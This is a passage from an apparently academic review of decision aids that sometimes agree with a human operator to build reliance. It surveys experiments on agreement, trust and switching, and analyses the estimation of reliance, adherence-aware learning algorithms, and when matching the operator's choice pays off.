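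A proper test varies how often the aid agrees with people at first, then gives everyone the same suggestions and counts how often they switch to them. Lu and Yin (2021) did this with 301 online workers in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Each worker predicted the outcomes of 30 speed dates, saw a model's prediction after making their own, and then gave a final answer. They never learned whether any answer was right. The first 20 cases were ones an earlier group had felt confident about. The model agreed with that group's majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the condition, but it was right on 70% of the cases in every condition. The last ten cases were ones people found hard, and everyone saw the same predictions for them.

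Agreement raised switching on the last ten cases, with workers from the high-agreement condition switching about half a standard deviation more than those from the low-agreement condition. They also rated the model as more accurate and more competent, although it was no better in their condition. They relied on the model more whether its later predictions were right or wrong.

This is the best evidence for the agreement effect, but it suggests a weaker effect than the equations can produce. The workers' initial answers actually matched the model's on 45% of the early cases in the low condition and 90% in the high one. With the parameter values used above, 20 trials at those rates would raise average belief from 0.5 to 0.54 in the low condition and to 0.72 in the high one. An operator with a threshold of 0.6 and little noise would usually ignore the aid at 0.54 and usually follow it at 0.72.

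The effect of earlier agreement on switching was also no longer significant overall when people knew how often the model was right. In a second experiment with 466 workers, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. This figure affected later switching. Among workers who saw the 80% figure, those who had agreed with the model more often switched slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance.

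Lu and Yin's explanation is that a person who often disagrees with an accurate model starts to doubt their own judgement. The doubt is reasonable because, on yes-or-no questions, someone who agrees half the time with a model that is right 80% of the time can be right on at most 70% of cases. Someone who agrees with it 80% of the time must be right on at least 60%, and may be right on all of them. Disagreement with an aid of known quality is thus a reason to rely on it more, whereas in Heintzman and Williams's equations it can only lower reliance.

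This is awkward for their aid, because they assume that the operator can see its capability on every trial. Lu and Yin's workers gave no sign of an agreement effect under the nearest comparable condition. (The match is imperfect: the workers saw one overall figure, once.)

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea in a different setting and found even less. The researchers asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. In the first phase, they switched between two equally accurate models so that the prediction shown matched the worker's own on one, five or nine of the ten hard cases. Only some workers learned the true outcome after each case. The researchers then measured reliance in a second phase of 15 cases, without feedback.

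Among the 493 people who passed the attention checks, early agreement with the aid had little effect on later reliance. Without feedback, people whose aid had agreed with them on five hard cases switched their answers about 9 percentage points more often than those whose aid had agreed on one. This result was borderline, though clearer on hard cases alone. Agreement on nine cases did not raise the rate further. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may regard an aid that nearly always agrees as redundant and one that nearly always disagrees as faulty. With feedback, agreement had no detectable effect.

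The study is not strong evidence that the effect is zero. It had about 27 participants in each of its 18 conditions, and the agreements came on cases where people were unsure, whereas Lu and Yin had used cases where people felt confident. This difference may matter because, in Lu and Yin's third experiment, people switched less after disagreement on confident cases than after disagreement on uncertain ones, but only if their agreements with the model had also come on confident cases. (Lu and Yin excluded about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.) An equation that treats every agreement alike leaves out this effect of confidence.

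The results of the two studies are consistent where they overlap. Agreement influences later reliance when people have little else to judge the aid by, and the influence weakens or disappears once they see outcomes or an accuracy figure. Agreement is therefore more likely to matter in a search that goes on for days without finding anyone than in the gambles, where players see both payoffs after most trials. A designer whose operators get regular feedback should set b₂ to zero unless data from those operators show otherwise.

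### From trust to switching

The other half of the model, in which belief in the aid leads to reliance on it, has firmer support. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each participant 30 problems with advice from a simulated assistant. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

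The researchers took the cases where the person and the assistant disagreed and grouped them by the trust rating from the previous problem. Across these groups, trust correlated with the rate of switching at between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task and the assistant. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

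These correlations are probably stronger than the relationship within any one person. Averaging within groups removes much of the individual variation, and because each group pools several people, some of the pattern may reflect that trusting people switch more. The experiment shows that an aid that gained trust would probably gain influence, but because it did not vary agreement, it does not show whether an aid can gain trust by agreeing.

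People's reliance on an aid seems to depend more on how competent they think it is than on how friendly they find it. *Rel-A.I* (2024) reports an experiment that varied a language model's greeting, in which perceived competence explained 33% of the variation in reliance and perceived warmth explained 7%. Agreeing with people should therefore increase their reliance mainly when it makes the aid look competent, as it did for Lu and Yin's workers before they knew the aid's accuracy.

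### Liking an aid that agrees

Most recent research on sycophancy, the tendency of some chatbots to agree too readily with their users, does not measure reliance, though it is often taken as evidence that agreement builds reliance. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a sycophantic model expressed more confidence in its ability and integrity. Confidence in ability is at least the right kind of belief for the reliance equations, but it doesn't show that someone who trusts a chatbot for taking their side in a quarrel would follow it when it says they are wrong.

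*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer experiment, in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI over three weeks or were in a group without one. On average, participants preferred to take advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among users of a sycophantic AI than among users of a neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted, and it was statistically associated with feeling understood, not with greater certainty. Agreement can therefore make people somewhat more inclined to ask for advice, which is valuable for an aid that people consult by choice. The operator in Heintzman and Williams's setting, however, sees a suggestion on every trial whether or not they want one.

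People also do not always prefer an advisor that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for work. Three AI advisors responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons drawn from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons drawn from the competing value. The third reasoned from the person's own values but recommended the opposite option.

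Park and colleagues asked people which of three advisors they would consult. The advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision received 40% of the choices. The one that agreed with both their reasons and their decision received 31%, and the one that agreed only with their decision received 29%. This preference is modest, since random choice would give each advisor a third. When asked which advisor they would use for new tasks, the same people did not reliably favour any of the three.

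This was not a test of matching. The "decision" was the option that the questionnaire scores favoured, which may not be what the person would have chosen, and nobody had the chance to switch. Still, the result suggests that an aid able to give reasons can also remain acceptable to the operator by recommending the better option and explaining it in terms of what the operator cares about.

A likeable presentation does not reliably change people's decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a flood-defence budget that experts recommended, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Some versions of the assistant praised the user's questions and added emojis, some explained their points through the user's job or hobbies, some did both and some did neither. With every version, most people who had first approved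 the budget later rejected it, and neither warmth nor personal framing made a detectable difference. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly followed the assistant more without trusting it more, so a designer cannot infer reliance from a satisfaction survey.

### Surer of the same choice

The effect of agreement on confidence is easier to detect than its effect on switching, and it may make the aid less helpful. When the program in the skin-lesion study matched a person's initial verdict and the person kept it, their confidence rose by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. Cao, Liu and Huang's counts imply that both verdicts were wrong in 64 of the 375 matching cases, so about a sixth of the time the program was reassuring someone who was mistaken.

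The higher confidence can carry over to later decisions. In the rearrest study, among people who received no feedback, those whose predictions had matched the model's more often in the first phase were more confident in their own predictions in the second, though the evidence for this was only suggestive. Their use of the model's advice did not increase correspondingly. Fogliato and colleagues ran the experiment to look for greater reliance on the model, but they more consistently found greater confidence in one's own predictions.

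People who are more confident in their own answer are less likely to adopt a conflicting suggestion. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and recorded their confidence on a five-point scale before revealing an AI's answer. When the two answers conflicted, each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's. For example, if people at one confidence level switched half the time, those one point higher would switch about 37% of the time. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small. The researchers also did not manipulate confidence, so the association may partly reflect that people feel surer when they have good grounds.

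Heintzman and Williams's equations leave out the operator's confidence. In the gambles, confidence could make a match harmful rather than helpful, because the operator faces the same pair of options 25 times. When the aid suggests A to win goodwill, it also signals that A was a good choice, even though it will later try to change that choice. An experiment could test whether the goodwill outweighs the added confidence by repeating the same decision, varying the matching and recording both, but none of these studies did that. Until one does, a designer who includes an agreement term should also include a term for confidence in the repeated choice, and check whether matching still helps when that term is larger.

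## Estimating the operator's next choice and current reliance

An aid that sometimes matches its suggestion to the operator's own choice needs two estimates on every trial: which option the operator will pick without help, and whether the operator would accept a different suggestion. Neither estimate can be derived from the other. For example, an operator who always chooses A is perfectly predictable, but that record doesn't show whether they would switch to B on advice.

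The aid can observe the operator's initial choice if the interface asks for it before showing a suggestion, as Lu and Yin's did. It has to predict the choice if the suggestion appears together with the options, or if the work is too urgent for an extra step. Planning ahead also requires prediction, because the operator has not yet made the later choices.

In the trials that Heintzman and Williams describe, the operator makes an initial choice before the suggestion arrives, but the aid still bases its suggestion on a prediction of that choice. Their program then uses the actual choice to determine whether the suggestion agreed with it. An interface that can record the choice could also pass it to the aid before the aid makes its suggestion, so a suggestion intended to match the choice would always do so.

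### Predicting the choice

Heintzman and Williams trained their predictor on data from the 2018 Choice Prediction Competition (CPC18), which contains roughly 694,000 choices from an experiment that Plonsky and colleagues reported. The predictor is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that reads a sequence item by item and carries information forward. It has four hidden layers of 128 units and more than 450,000 adjustable weights. It calculates the probability that a person will choose each option from their last five choices and the numbers describing the gambles. It correctly predicted about 83% of the choices held back from training. The version used to test the aid was trained on part of the data and predicted about 80%.

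An aid that tries to match the operator's choice, and predicts it with 80% accuracy, disagrees by accident on one trial in five. With the parameter values used earlier, this lowers the operator's long-run belief in the aid's capability only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.84. A more serious mistake can occur when the operator is about to choose B, the better gamble, and the aid wrongly predicts A. The aid then suggests A, and an operator who is unexpectedly relying on it switches to the worse gamble.

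More recent models have barely improved on this accuracy, but they can be far simpler. Ma, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *OptScientist*, used an automated search to find short formulas that predict the CPC18 choices. One formula gives each option a score made up of three parts:

- the option's current value
- a penalty if choosing it would mean switching from the last choice
- a bonus for what it would have paid on the last trial, had the person chosen it

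The formula has five fitted constants and predicts 82.9% of choices. The strongest machine-learning models, with thousands of parameters, level off at about 83%. These figures come from different test sets, so small differences between them mean little. Still, a larger network seems unlikely to help much. The remaining errors probably come from real variability in people's choices or from influences the data set does not record.

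When an aid weighs the chance of a match against the chance of a switch, the accuracy of the predicted probabilities matters as well as the share of correct predictions. A related formula from Ma and colleagues, with seven constants, produced probabilities that differed from the actual frequencies by about 12 percentage points on average.

Language models can also predict choices, particularly when the options are described in text. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) reports state-of-the-art predictions from a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, though it also found a gap between problems posed in words and in numbers. Centaur, a language model trained on records of psychology experiments, predicts a person's next choice well when it has that person's real history. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found it much less reliable at generating a whole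 series of choices. In a task where the better of two options changed at trial 50, some runs of Centaur never adapted. A designer could use such a model to predict an operator's next choice, but should hesitate to use it to simulate an operator.

An aid can also make its own predictions less accurate, because once its suggestions influence final choices, the operator's recent history partly reflects the aid and not the operator's preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) analyses a more powerful assistant, a robot that sees which option a person asks for and decides which one to carry out. Carrying out the person's most frequent request works well if the person usually knows what is best, but if the person is still learning from the payoffs, early bad luck with the better option can leave the pair permanently stuck on the worse one. An aid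 that repeatedly suggests the operator's habitual choice could cause a milder version of this problem. Heintzman and Williams could not have detected it, because the initial choices in their study came from the recorded data whatever the aid suggested.

### Estimating reliance by simulation

Heintzman and Williams's aid estimates reliance by running its own copy of the reliance equations. After each trial, it updates the copy with the capability figure and the agreement or disagreement that the operator saw. If the copy's reliance value reaches the threshold, the aid predicts that the operator will rely on it.

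The copy is useful only if its parameters are close to the operator's. These are b₁, b₂, s and the threshold, and the aid estimates them by approximate Bayesian computation. This method is meant for models that are easy to simulate but for which the probability of the data is hard to write down. It works as follows:

1. Draw a value for each parameter at random from its allowed range.
2. Run the equations with those values over the trials so far, recording when the simulated operator relies on the aid.
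3. Reduce the simulated record and the observed record to a few summary statistics. Heintzman and Williams use the mean, the variance and the skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets of statistics. Keep the draw if the distance is below a limit, which Heintzman and Williams set at 0.5, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat many times. The draws that remain show which parameter values are plausible, and they become the starting point for the next update.

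Heintzman and Williams list 10,000 samples and a batch size of 100,000. The aid updates its estimates every ten games, or 250 trials, and a new operator arrives after 30 games. Each operator so benefits from only two updates, and the aid depends on its initial guess for the first third of the session.

The summary statistics discard most of the information in the data. In the published algorithm, the reliance record is a list of ones and zeros. The mean of such a list determines its variance and skewness, so the three statistics contain only the share of trials on which the operator relied on the aid, which is not enough to estimate four parameters. An operator who relied on the aid for 125 trials and then never again would produce the same statistics as one who alternated. The limit of 0.5 is also loose. For an operator who relied on the aid half the time, it accepts any draw that gives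 a rate between about 38% and 62%. Better statistics would preserve the order of events, for example by recording the reliance rate in each game, and separately after agreements and after disagreements.

Yes-or-no decisions may not be enough to estimate every parameter separately. *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) models a patient who becomes less willing to follow treatment because of the burden of earlier treatments. Doubling every treatment's burden while halving the patient's sensitivity to it would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged, so no amount of data could distinguish the two sets of values. The model therefore fixes one treatment's burden at 1 and measures the other's relative to it. Before fitting the reliance equations, a designer should simulate operators with known parameters and check that the fitting method recovers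 those parameters.

### Trials that reveal nothing

A more basic problem is that the aid often cannot observe reliance. If the operator picked A and the aid suggests A, the final choice is A whether or not the operator relies on the aid. The aid can tell the difference only when its suggestion differs from the operator's initial choice.

Heintzman and Williams's simulation avoids this problem by using information that a real aid would not have. On every trial, including those where the suggestion matched, the program adds the simulated operator's true reliance state to the data used for estimation. Their results therefore show how well the method works when reliance is always visible. A simple fix is to discard the matching trials from both the observed record and each simulated record before comparing them.

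The repair leaves less data, and the aid's own rule makes the shortage worse. When the aid estimates that the operator will not rely on it, it suggests the predicted choice. It then gets evidence that could correct a wrong estimate only when the prediction is wrong and the suggestion differs from the operator's initial choice. At 80% accuracy, an aid that suggested the predicted choice on all 250 trials between updates would differ from the initial choice on about 50 of them. If the aid could observe the initial choice and matched it on every trial, it would get no evidence about reliance.

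A different ambiguity arises if nobody records the initial choice. Take the operator who chooses B on 40% of trials without help and follows a suggestion of B half of the time. The final choice is then B on 70% of trials. An aid that counted every B as a suggestion followed would put the adherence level at 0.7 when it is really 0.5. If the aid knows the baseline, it can correct for coincidences:

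adherence level = (share of B − baseline share of B) / (1 − baseline share of B) = (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.5

The correction becomes unreliable when the operator usually picks B anyway. With a baseline share of 90%, even 100 trials give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.22.

### Probes, ratings and response times

The most direct remedy is for the aid to disagree occasionally on purpose. If the operator favours A and the aid suggests B as a probe, it loses only the goodwill it would have earned by suggesting A. The aid should pick its probes at random from the trials on which it would otherwise agree with the operator. If it probes only when it predicts that the operator will accept, it will overestimate reliance.

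Probes provide information slowly. Probing on one trial in twenty gives about 12 probes in 250 trials, enough to estimate a reliance rate near 50% to within roughly 28 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes nearly 100 probes. Data from earlier operators can supply a starting estimate, but that estimate will be wrong for an unusual operator.

Pulick and colleagues analyse scheduled probes for health apps. In every block of days, a fixed share of the recommendations must be random, and the rest can follow any rule. They prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of days, so halving the error takes four times as many days. In the gambles, random probes would sometimes suggest A to someone who had chosen B, which can only lose points. Restricting probes to suggestions of B avoids that loss, but the aid cannot learn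 how the operator responds to bad advice.

Confidence ratings can provide some evidence even on trials where the aid and the operator agree. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with visual puzzles, people who were surer of their answers were less likely to switch. An aid that records confidence with the initial choice can therefore estimate what the operator would have done if it had disagreed. It still needs some real disagreements to learn how a particular operator's ratings relate to switching. Ratings also interrupt the work, and Heintzman and Williams designed their method to avoid asking operators how much they trust the aid.

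Recording response times requires no extra effort from the operator. By Hick's law, people take longer to choose when they are less certain, so a slow initial choice may indicate that the operator is open to advice. This evidence is indirect, because a slow operator may simply be tired or distracted. Response times may also add little if the aid already predicts choices well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that, under Hick's law, a model that perfectly reproduced people's choice probabilities would also predict their response times. For an aid with a good choice predictor, the informative trials are probably those on which the operator is unusually slow for that problem.

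### Learning adherence during use

Estimating how likely the operator is to follow a suggestion is worthwhile only when the estimate can change which suggestion is best. This happens when the operator's final choice affects the next situation, or when the operator is more likely to follow suggestions for some options than for others.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, cover both cases by defining adherence as the probability that the person carries out the advised action, for whatever reason. By this definition, the operator in the last example has an adherence of 0.7 for B, and simple counting gives the right answer. Adherence can vary with the situation and the advice.

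One of their algorithms starts by assuming perfect adherence everywhere. In each episode (one run through the task), it computes the best advice under its current adherence values, gives that advice and counts how often the person takes it. It then sets each adherence value to the observed frequency plus a safety margin that shrinks as the count grows. The algorithm soon becomes less inclined to give advice that the person rarely takes, while advice it has seldom tried keeps a high assumed value and is tried again. This optimism is safe because higher adherence can never reduce the best achievable reward, provided that advice never makes an action less likely. The algorithm's forecasts therefore tend to be too high until it has enough data to correct them.

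With high probability, the number of episodes in which the advice falls more than ε short of the best possible reward is at most of the order of

H² × S² × A / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. The guarantee requires the designer to know how the task works and what the person would do without advice. It is also weak at human scales. Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated players of a small video game with about 20 steps, 140 situations and 3 actions. Even if ε is a whole point, the expression comes to over 23 million episodes. Worst-case bounds are usually very pessimistic, and the algorithm did better in the simulations than a general-purpose competitor, but the theorem does not promise that any one person will play long enough to benefit.

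When the designer knows neither the task nor the person's habits, another algorithm from Chen and colleagues explores first and then plans. Its bound grows with the fifth power of H. During exploration, it chooses advice to gather information rather than to help the person, which is hard to justify when that person is treating patients or searching for someone.

Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, also allow for an unknown task, but use a single adherence level for all situations. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. Their version keeps a running average of how often the person follows a recommendation and uses it to weight two possible futures, one in which the person takes the next recommendation and one in which they revert to the baseline. They prove that the learned values converge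 to the correct ones, but not how quickly. (The proof requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, while their simulations keep it fixed at 0.9.)

The algorithm requires a known baseline that prescribes exactly one action in each situation, so that it can distinguish a followed recommendation from a baseline choice. It still cannot distinguish them when the recommendation is the baseline action. If that happens half of the time and the algorithm counts those cases as followed, a person with a true adherence level of 0.5 will appear to have one of 0.75. The solution, as with approximate Bayesian computation, is to leave such trials out of the average.

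Another approach is to learn which final choices follow each suggestion, without asking why the operator made them. Dave and colleagues train a neural network to do this. One of its inputs is whether the last two final choices matched the suggestions. Coincidental matches do little harm because the network only has to predict behaviour. But Dave and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated runs of about 50 steps each, far more data than one operator could supply.

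*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* applies the same idea to logs of past responses, adding noise to each record to protect privacy. If the designer knows a limit on how often people deviate, then before consulting the logs the method can reject recommendations whose best case is worse than another's worst case. The bounds on lost performance assume that people's responses did not change while the logs were collected. The test used synthetic drivers.

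The algorithm's objective also matters. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026), a moderator advises several parties, learns from whether they comply or deviate, and aims to leave them little incentive to deviate. An aid with that aim could succeed in the gambles by always suggesting A to an operator who already prefers A, even though this would add no points.

Most of these methods treat the person's responses as fixed, so they adapt slowly when reliance changes. Suppose an operator accepts 80% of suggestions over 100 disagreements, then 40% over the next 50. A running average over all 150 would still be 67%. Averaging over only the last 20 disagreements would respond faster, but with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

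Pulick and colleagues instead model the change itself, with equations in which part of a patient's capacity to engage with treatment carries over from one day to the next. Compared with an app that knew the patient's parameters from the start, their learning algorithm has a total loss that grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average daily loss shrinks towards zero. A designer could add agreement to these equations as another influence on later reliance. But the guarantee depends on daily self-reports measuring the patient's capacity exactly. Random errors in those reports would tend to make capacity look less persistent than it is, and an aid fitted to them would underestimate how long a suggestion's effects last.

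## Choosing between the operator's option and the best option

Once the aid has estimated the operator's next choice and current reliance, it has to pick a suggestion. Heintzman and Williams apply the same rule on every trial:

```
predicted_choice = predict(situation, last five choices)

if estimated_reliance_value >= estimated_threshold:
    suggestion = expected_optimal_option
else:
    suggestion = predicted_choice

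observe the final choice
update the reliance estimate
```

A suggestion that the operator will ignore does not affect the current score, so the aid can use it to make the operator rely on the aid more later. If an operator who favours A in the gambles will follow the aid, suggesting A loses 0.05 points, so the aid should suggest B.

In the study of Alibaba's warehouses that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, the researchers tried something similar. They changed the recommended box for orders on which they expected the packer to overrule the algorithm more often than not. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. A packer who gets an acceptable box at once probably saves time on that order, whatever happens on the next, so these results are not evidence of an agreement effect.

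### When matching pays

Whether the rule helps depends on how highly the operator must think of the aid before relying on it. The calculation below is a simplification and does not come from Heintzman and Williams. It uses their belief equation, ignores the noise and the lag between belief and the reliance value, and follows only the average belief. It assumes that:

- b₁ and b₂ are both 0.02, and capability is 0.7
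- without help, the operator picks the best option half of the time
- the aid predicts the operator's choice correctly 80% of the time, whichever option it is
- the operator relies on the aid whenever belief is at or above a threshold.

If the suggestion matches the initial choice on a share p of trials, average belief stops changing when

0.02 × (0.7 − belief) + 0.02 × (2p − 1) × (1 − belief) = 0,

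which gives belief = 1 − 0.15/p. An always-best aid matches the operator on half of the trials, so belief settles at 0.70. An aid that always tries to match succeeds on 80% of them, and belief settles at 0.8125.

With a threshold below 0.70, matching has no long-run benefit, because the operator comes to rely on an always-best aid anyway. The aid then corrects every choice the operator would have got wrong, which is half of all choices. Matching can only speed this up. If belief starts at 0.5 and the threshold is 0.65, belief reaches the threshold after 69 trials with an always-best aid and 21 with a matching aid. In the gambles, the 48 trials saved are worth about 1.2 points in total.

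Matching the operator's option helps when the threshold is between 0.70 and 0.8125. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, an aid that always suggests the best option leaves belief at 0.70, so the operator ignores it and it improves no choices. Under the match-or-optimise rule, belief stays near 0.75. There, each attempt to match raises belief by 0.002 on average, and each suggestion of the best option lowers it by 0.001. The aid can therefore suggest the best option twice for every attempt to match, or on two thirds of trials. The operator would have chosen wrongly on half of those trials, so the aid improves one third of all choices.

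Neither approach works above 0.8125, because the operator never comes to rely on the aid, even if it always tries to match the operator's initial choice. An interface that records that choice would raise the limit to 0.85, because every match would then succeed.

| Threshold | Choices improved by an always-best aid | Trials on which the rule can suggest the best option | Choices improved by the rule |
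|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.72 | 0 | 88% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.78 | 0 | 39% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 17% | 8% |
| 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for the always-best aid are slightly too low, because a chance run of agreement would sometimes raise belief above the threshold. This would happen on roughly 4% of trials at 0.75 and a quarter of trials at 0.72.

The boundaries also depend on the assumptions. If the operator picks the best option on only 40% of trials, an always-best aid disagrees more often and belief settles at 0.625, so matching becomes worthwhile at a lower threshold. A drawback of always-best advice under these equations is that it most often contradicts the operators who need the aid most.

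If the belief equation is repaired so that a disagreement subtracts b₂ × belief, long-run belief becomes the average of the capability and the share of agreement. That average is 0.60 for an aid that always suggests the best option and 0.75 for one that always matches the operator's choice. Heintzman and Williams give their operators thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. With the values used here, matching is pointless in the long run for practically all of these operators under the paper's printed equation, but useful for about half of them under the repaired one.

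In this example, if the aid built up a reserve of goodwill for later use, it could suggest the best option much less often. For an operator whose threshold is 0.75, holding belief at 0.78 would let the aid suggest the best option on 39% of trials instead of 67%.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, prove a similar result for an online seller who can pass off poor phones as good ones, and whose buyers see a public honesty score. If the score adjusts slowly, no policy earns the seller more than holding it at a single well-chosen level. The seller can do this by being honest when the score is below a cutoff and dishonest when it is above, so long cycles of building up credibility and then using it up bring no extra gain. The match-or-optimise rule also uses a single cutoff. An aid with noisy estimates might still benefit from a small reserve, since a single cutoff leaves no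 margin for error.

### How many trials remain

Heintzman and Williams give the aid the number of trials in advance, but their rule never uses it. The operator's reliance on the aid no longer matters after the last trial, so on that trial the aid should always suggest the best option, however unlikely the operator is to follow it.

Earlier in the series, the aid has to compare a possible loss now with a possible gain later. Suppose the operator favours the worse option but would accept the better one with probability q. Matching gives up q times the gap in expected reward. Suppose also that matching, compared with disagreeing, raises the chance that the operator follows each of the next n corrections by d. If the gap is always the same size, matching is worthwhile only when

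d × n > q.

If q is 20% and d is one percentage point, the aid needs more than 20 later corrections to recover the loss. With an operator who favours A on 60% of trials, that would take about 33 trials, but a game lasts only 25.

Building reliance also takes time. In the calculation above, raising belief from 0.5 to 0.75 takes 50 trials of matching. That is a small part of a 750-trial session, but an aid used for only one game would match on every trial, which would raise belief to only about 0.67 and improve none of the operator's choices.

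The best timing depends on how long operators remember. In Cai and Zhang (2024), in *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits*, a person follows each recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Certain options raise trust when the aid recommends them, and the rest lower it. Trust is

(1 + recommendations that raised trust) / (2 + all recommendations so far).

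Cai and Zhang assume that recommending the best option raises trust, so a conflict can arise only while the aid is still identifying that option. A standard learning algorithm, which keeps recommending options whose value is uncertain, can lower trust so much that the person stops following its recommendations. Its total loss then grows almost in proportion to the number of trials. Cai and Zhang's algorithm first identifies which recommendations lower trust and then avoids them, and its total loss grows only with about the square root of the number of trials.

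The gambles could violate their assumption. Suppose the operator always chooses A when unaided, suggestions of A raise trust and suggestions of B lower it. Under the same formula, the expected number of switches to B in a 25-trial game is:

| Aid's suggestions | Expected switches to B |
|---|---|
| B every time | 2.9 |
| A and B alternately, starting with A | 6.6 |
| A nine times, then B sixteen times | 9.3 |

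The last sequence is the best possible. For any given number of A suggestions, making them first lets every later suggestion of B benefit from the trust they build. This operator weighs all 25 trials equally, so trust built early never fades. It does fade in Heintzman and Williams's equations, where, with b₁ at 0.02, a lead in belief halves about every 34 trials under an always-best aid. Building trust first and using it later therefore suits a short game with a known end. In a long session, it is better to hold belief near the threshold and switch to suggesting the best option towards the end.

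An aid that plans further ahead may defer less to the person. In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace*, Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues (2026) simulated an app that advises workers to rest or drink water. One version planned two steps ahead and the other learned a policy for the long run. For some types of worker, the two-step version held back advice because breaks reduce working time, and it lost their trust when their health declined. The long-run version advised them from the start. It often had better overall results, though the two-step version was competitive and sometimes did better. Workers in this model come to trust an app that warns them when they need it.

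### The size of the stake

The rule treats trivial and critical choices alike. When the gaps differ, the aid should compare q times today's gap with d times the sum of the later gaps. It should then disagree with the operator only on decisions that matter. In a search for a lost person, it might accept the operator's order for sweeping two equally promising sectors, but object if the operator is about to skip the sector where the person most probably is.

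*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of something close to this with people. A robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and a person can step in and move any object themselves. Moving the glass earns the team 3 points, but dropping it loses 9. There is no penalty for dropping a bottle. A robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth the most, while one that planned around trust moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stopped the second robot from taking the glass 31% less often than the first, and its teams earned more points.

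The result supports the idea of building trust where little is at stake, but the robot built trust by succeeding at easy tasks rather than by agreeing with someone. It also lost little by waiting, since it had to clear every object anyway. An aid that suggests a worse option to win goodwill may permanently lose the reward from the better one.

The experiment also points to a weakness in using one reliance threshold for every decision. People with little trust in the robot still let it take the bottles, but tended to step in for the glass. Because an operator who accepts low-stakes suggestions may well reject high-stakes ones, a designer should estimate reliance separately for each.

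When the stakes change predictably, it can also make sense for an aid to build up credibility and then use it up. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's simulations, such cycles helped when demand was seasonal but were otherwise useless. If the critical decisions are expected in the afternoon, the aid could accept more of the operator's choices in the morning.

Higher reliance can also be harmful. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten, so the person should have stepped in. A policy designed to maximise trust earned an average of −1.65 points, while one designed to maximise reward earned −1.36, partly by lowering trust. Heintzman and Williams acknowledge that an aid may need to reduce reliance when the operator is using it unsafely, but they leave this to future work.

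### When the estimates are wrong

The aid can make two opposite mistakes about reliance. It can suggest the best option to an operator who is ignoring it, or try to match an operator who would have followed better advice. Their costs depend on whether agreement really builds reliance. For the operator with a threshold of 0.75, they are:

| Mistake | Agreement builds reliance, and many trials remain | No agreement effect, or the last trial |
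|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the best option to an operator who ignores it | 0.025 points, lost later | Nothing |
| Trying to match an operator who would have followed | 0.025 points now, regained later | 0.025 points, lost for good |

The 0.025 is half of the 0.05-point gap, because this operator picks the worse option half the time. The first mistake leaves belief 0.003 lower than an attempt to match would have. To make up the difference, the aid must later replace one suggestion of the best option with an attempt to match. The second mistake leaves belief 0.003 higher, so the aid can later suggest the best option one extra time.

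An aid should therefore favour the best option unless there is good evidence that agreeing with operators affects how much they rely on it. Workers in Lu and Yin's study showed no clear effect of agreement once they knew how accurate the model was, so for operators who know the aid's accuracy, needlessly matching their choice is probably the worse mistake.

A persistent error in the estimated threshold does more damage. If the true threshold is 0.75 and the aid estimates 0.72, the aid lets the operator's belief stay around 0.72, just below the level needed, and improves almost no choices. If the true threshold is 0.65 and the aid estimates 0.75, it matches the operator's option unnecessarily on a third of trials and improves a third of all choices when it could have improved half. The first error does more harm but is easier to notice, because the operator keeps rejecting suggestions that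 the aid expected them to accept. The second can last much longer because matching suggestions provide so little information about reliance.

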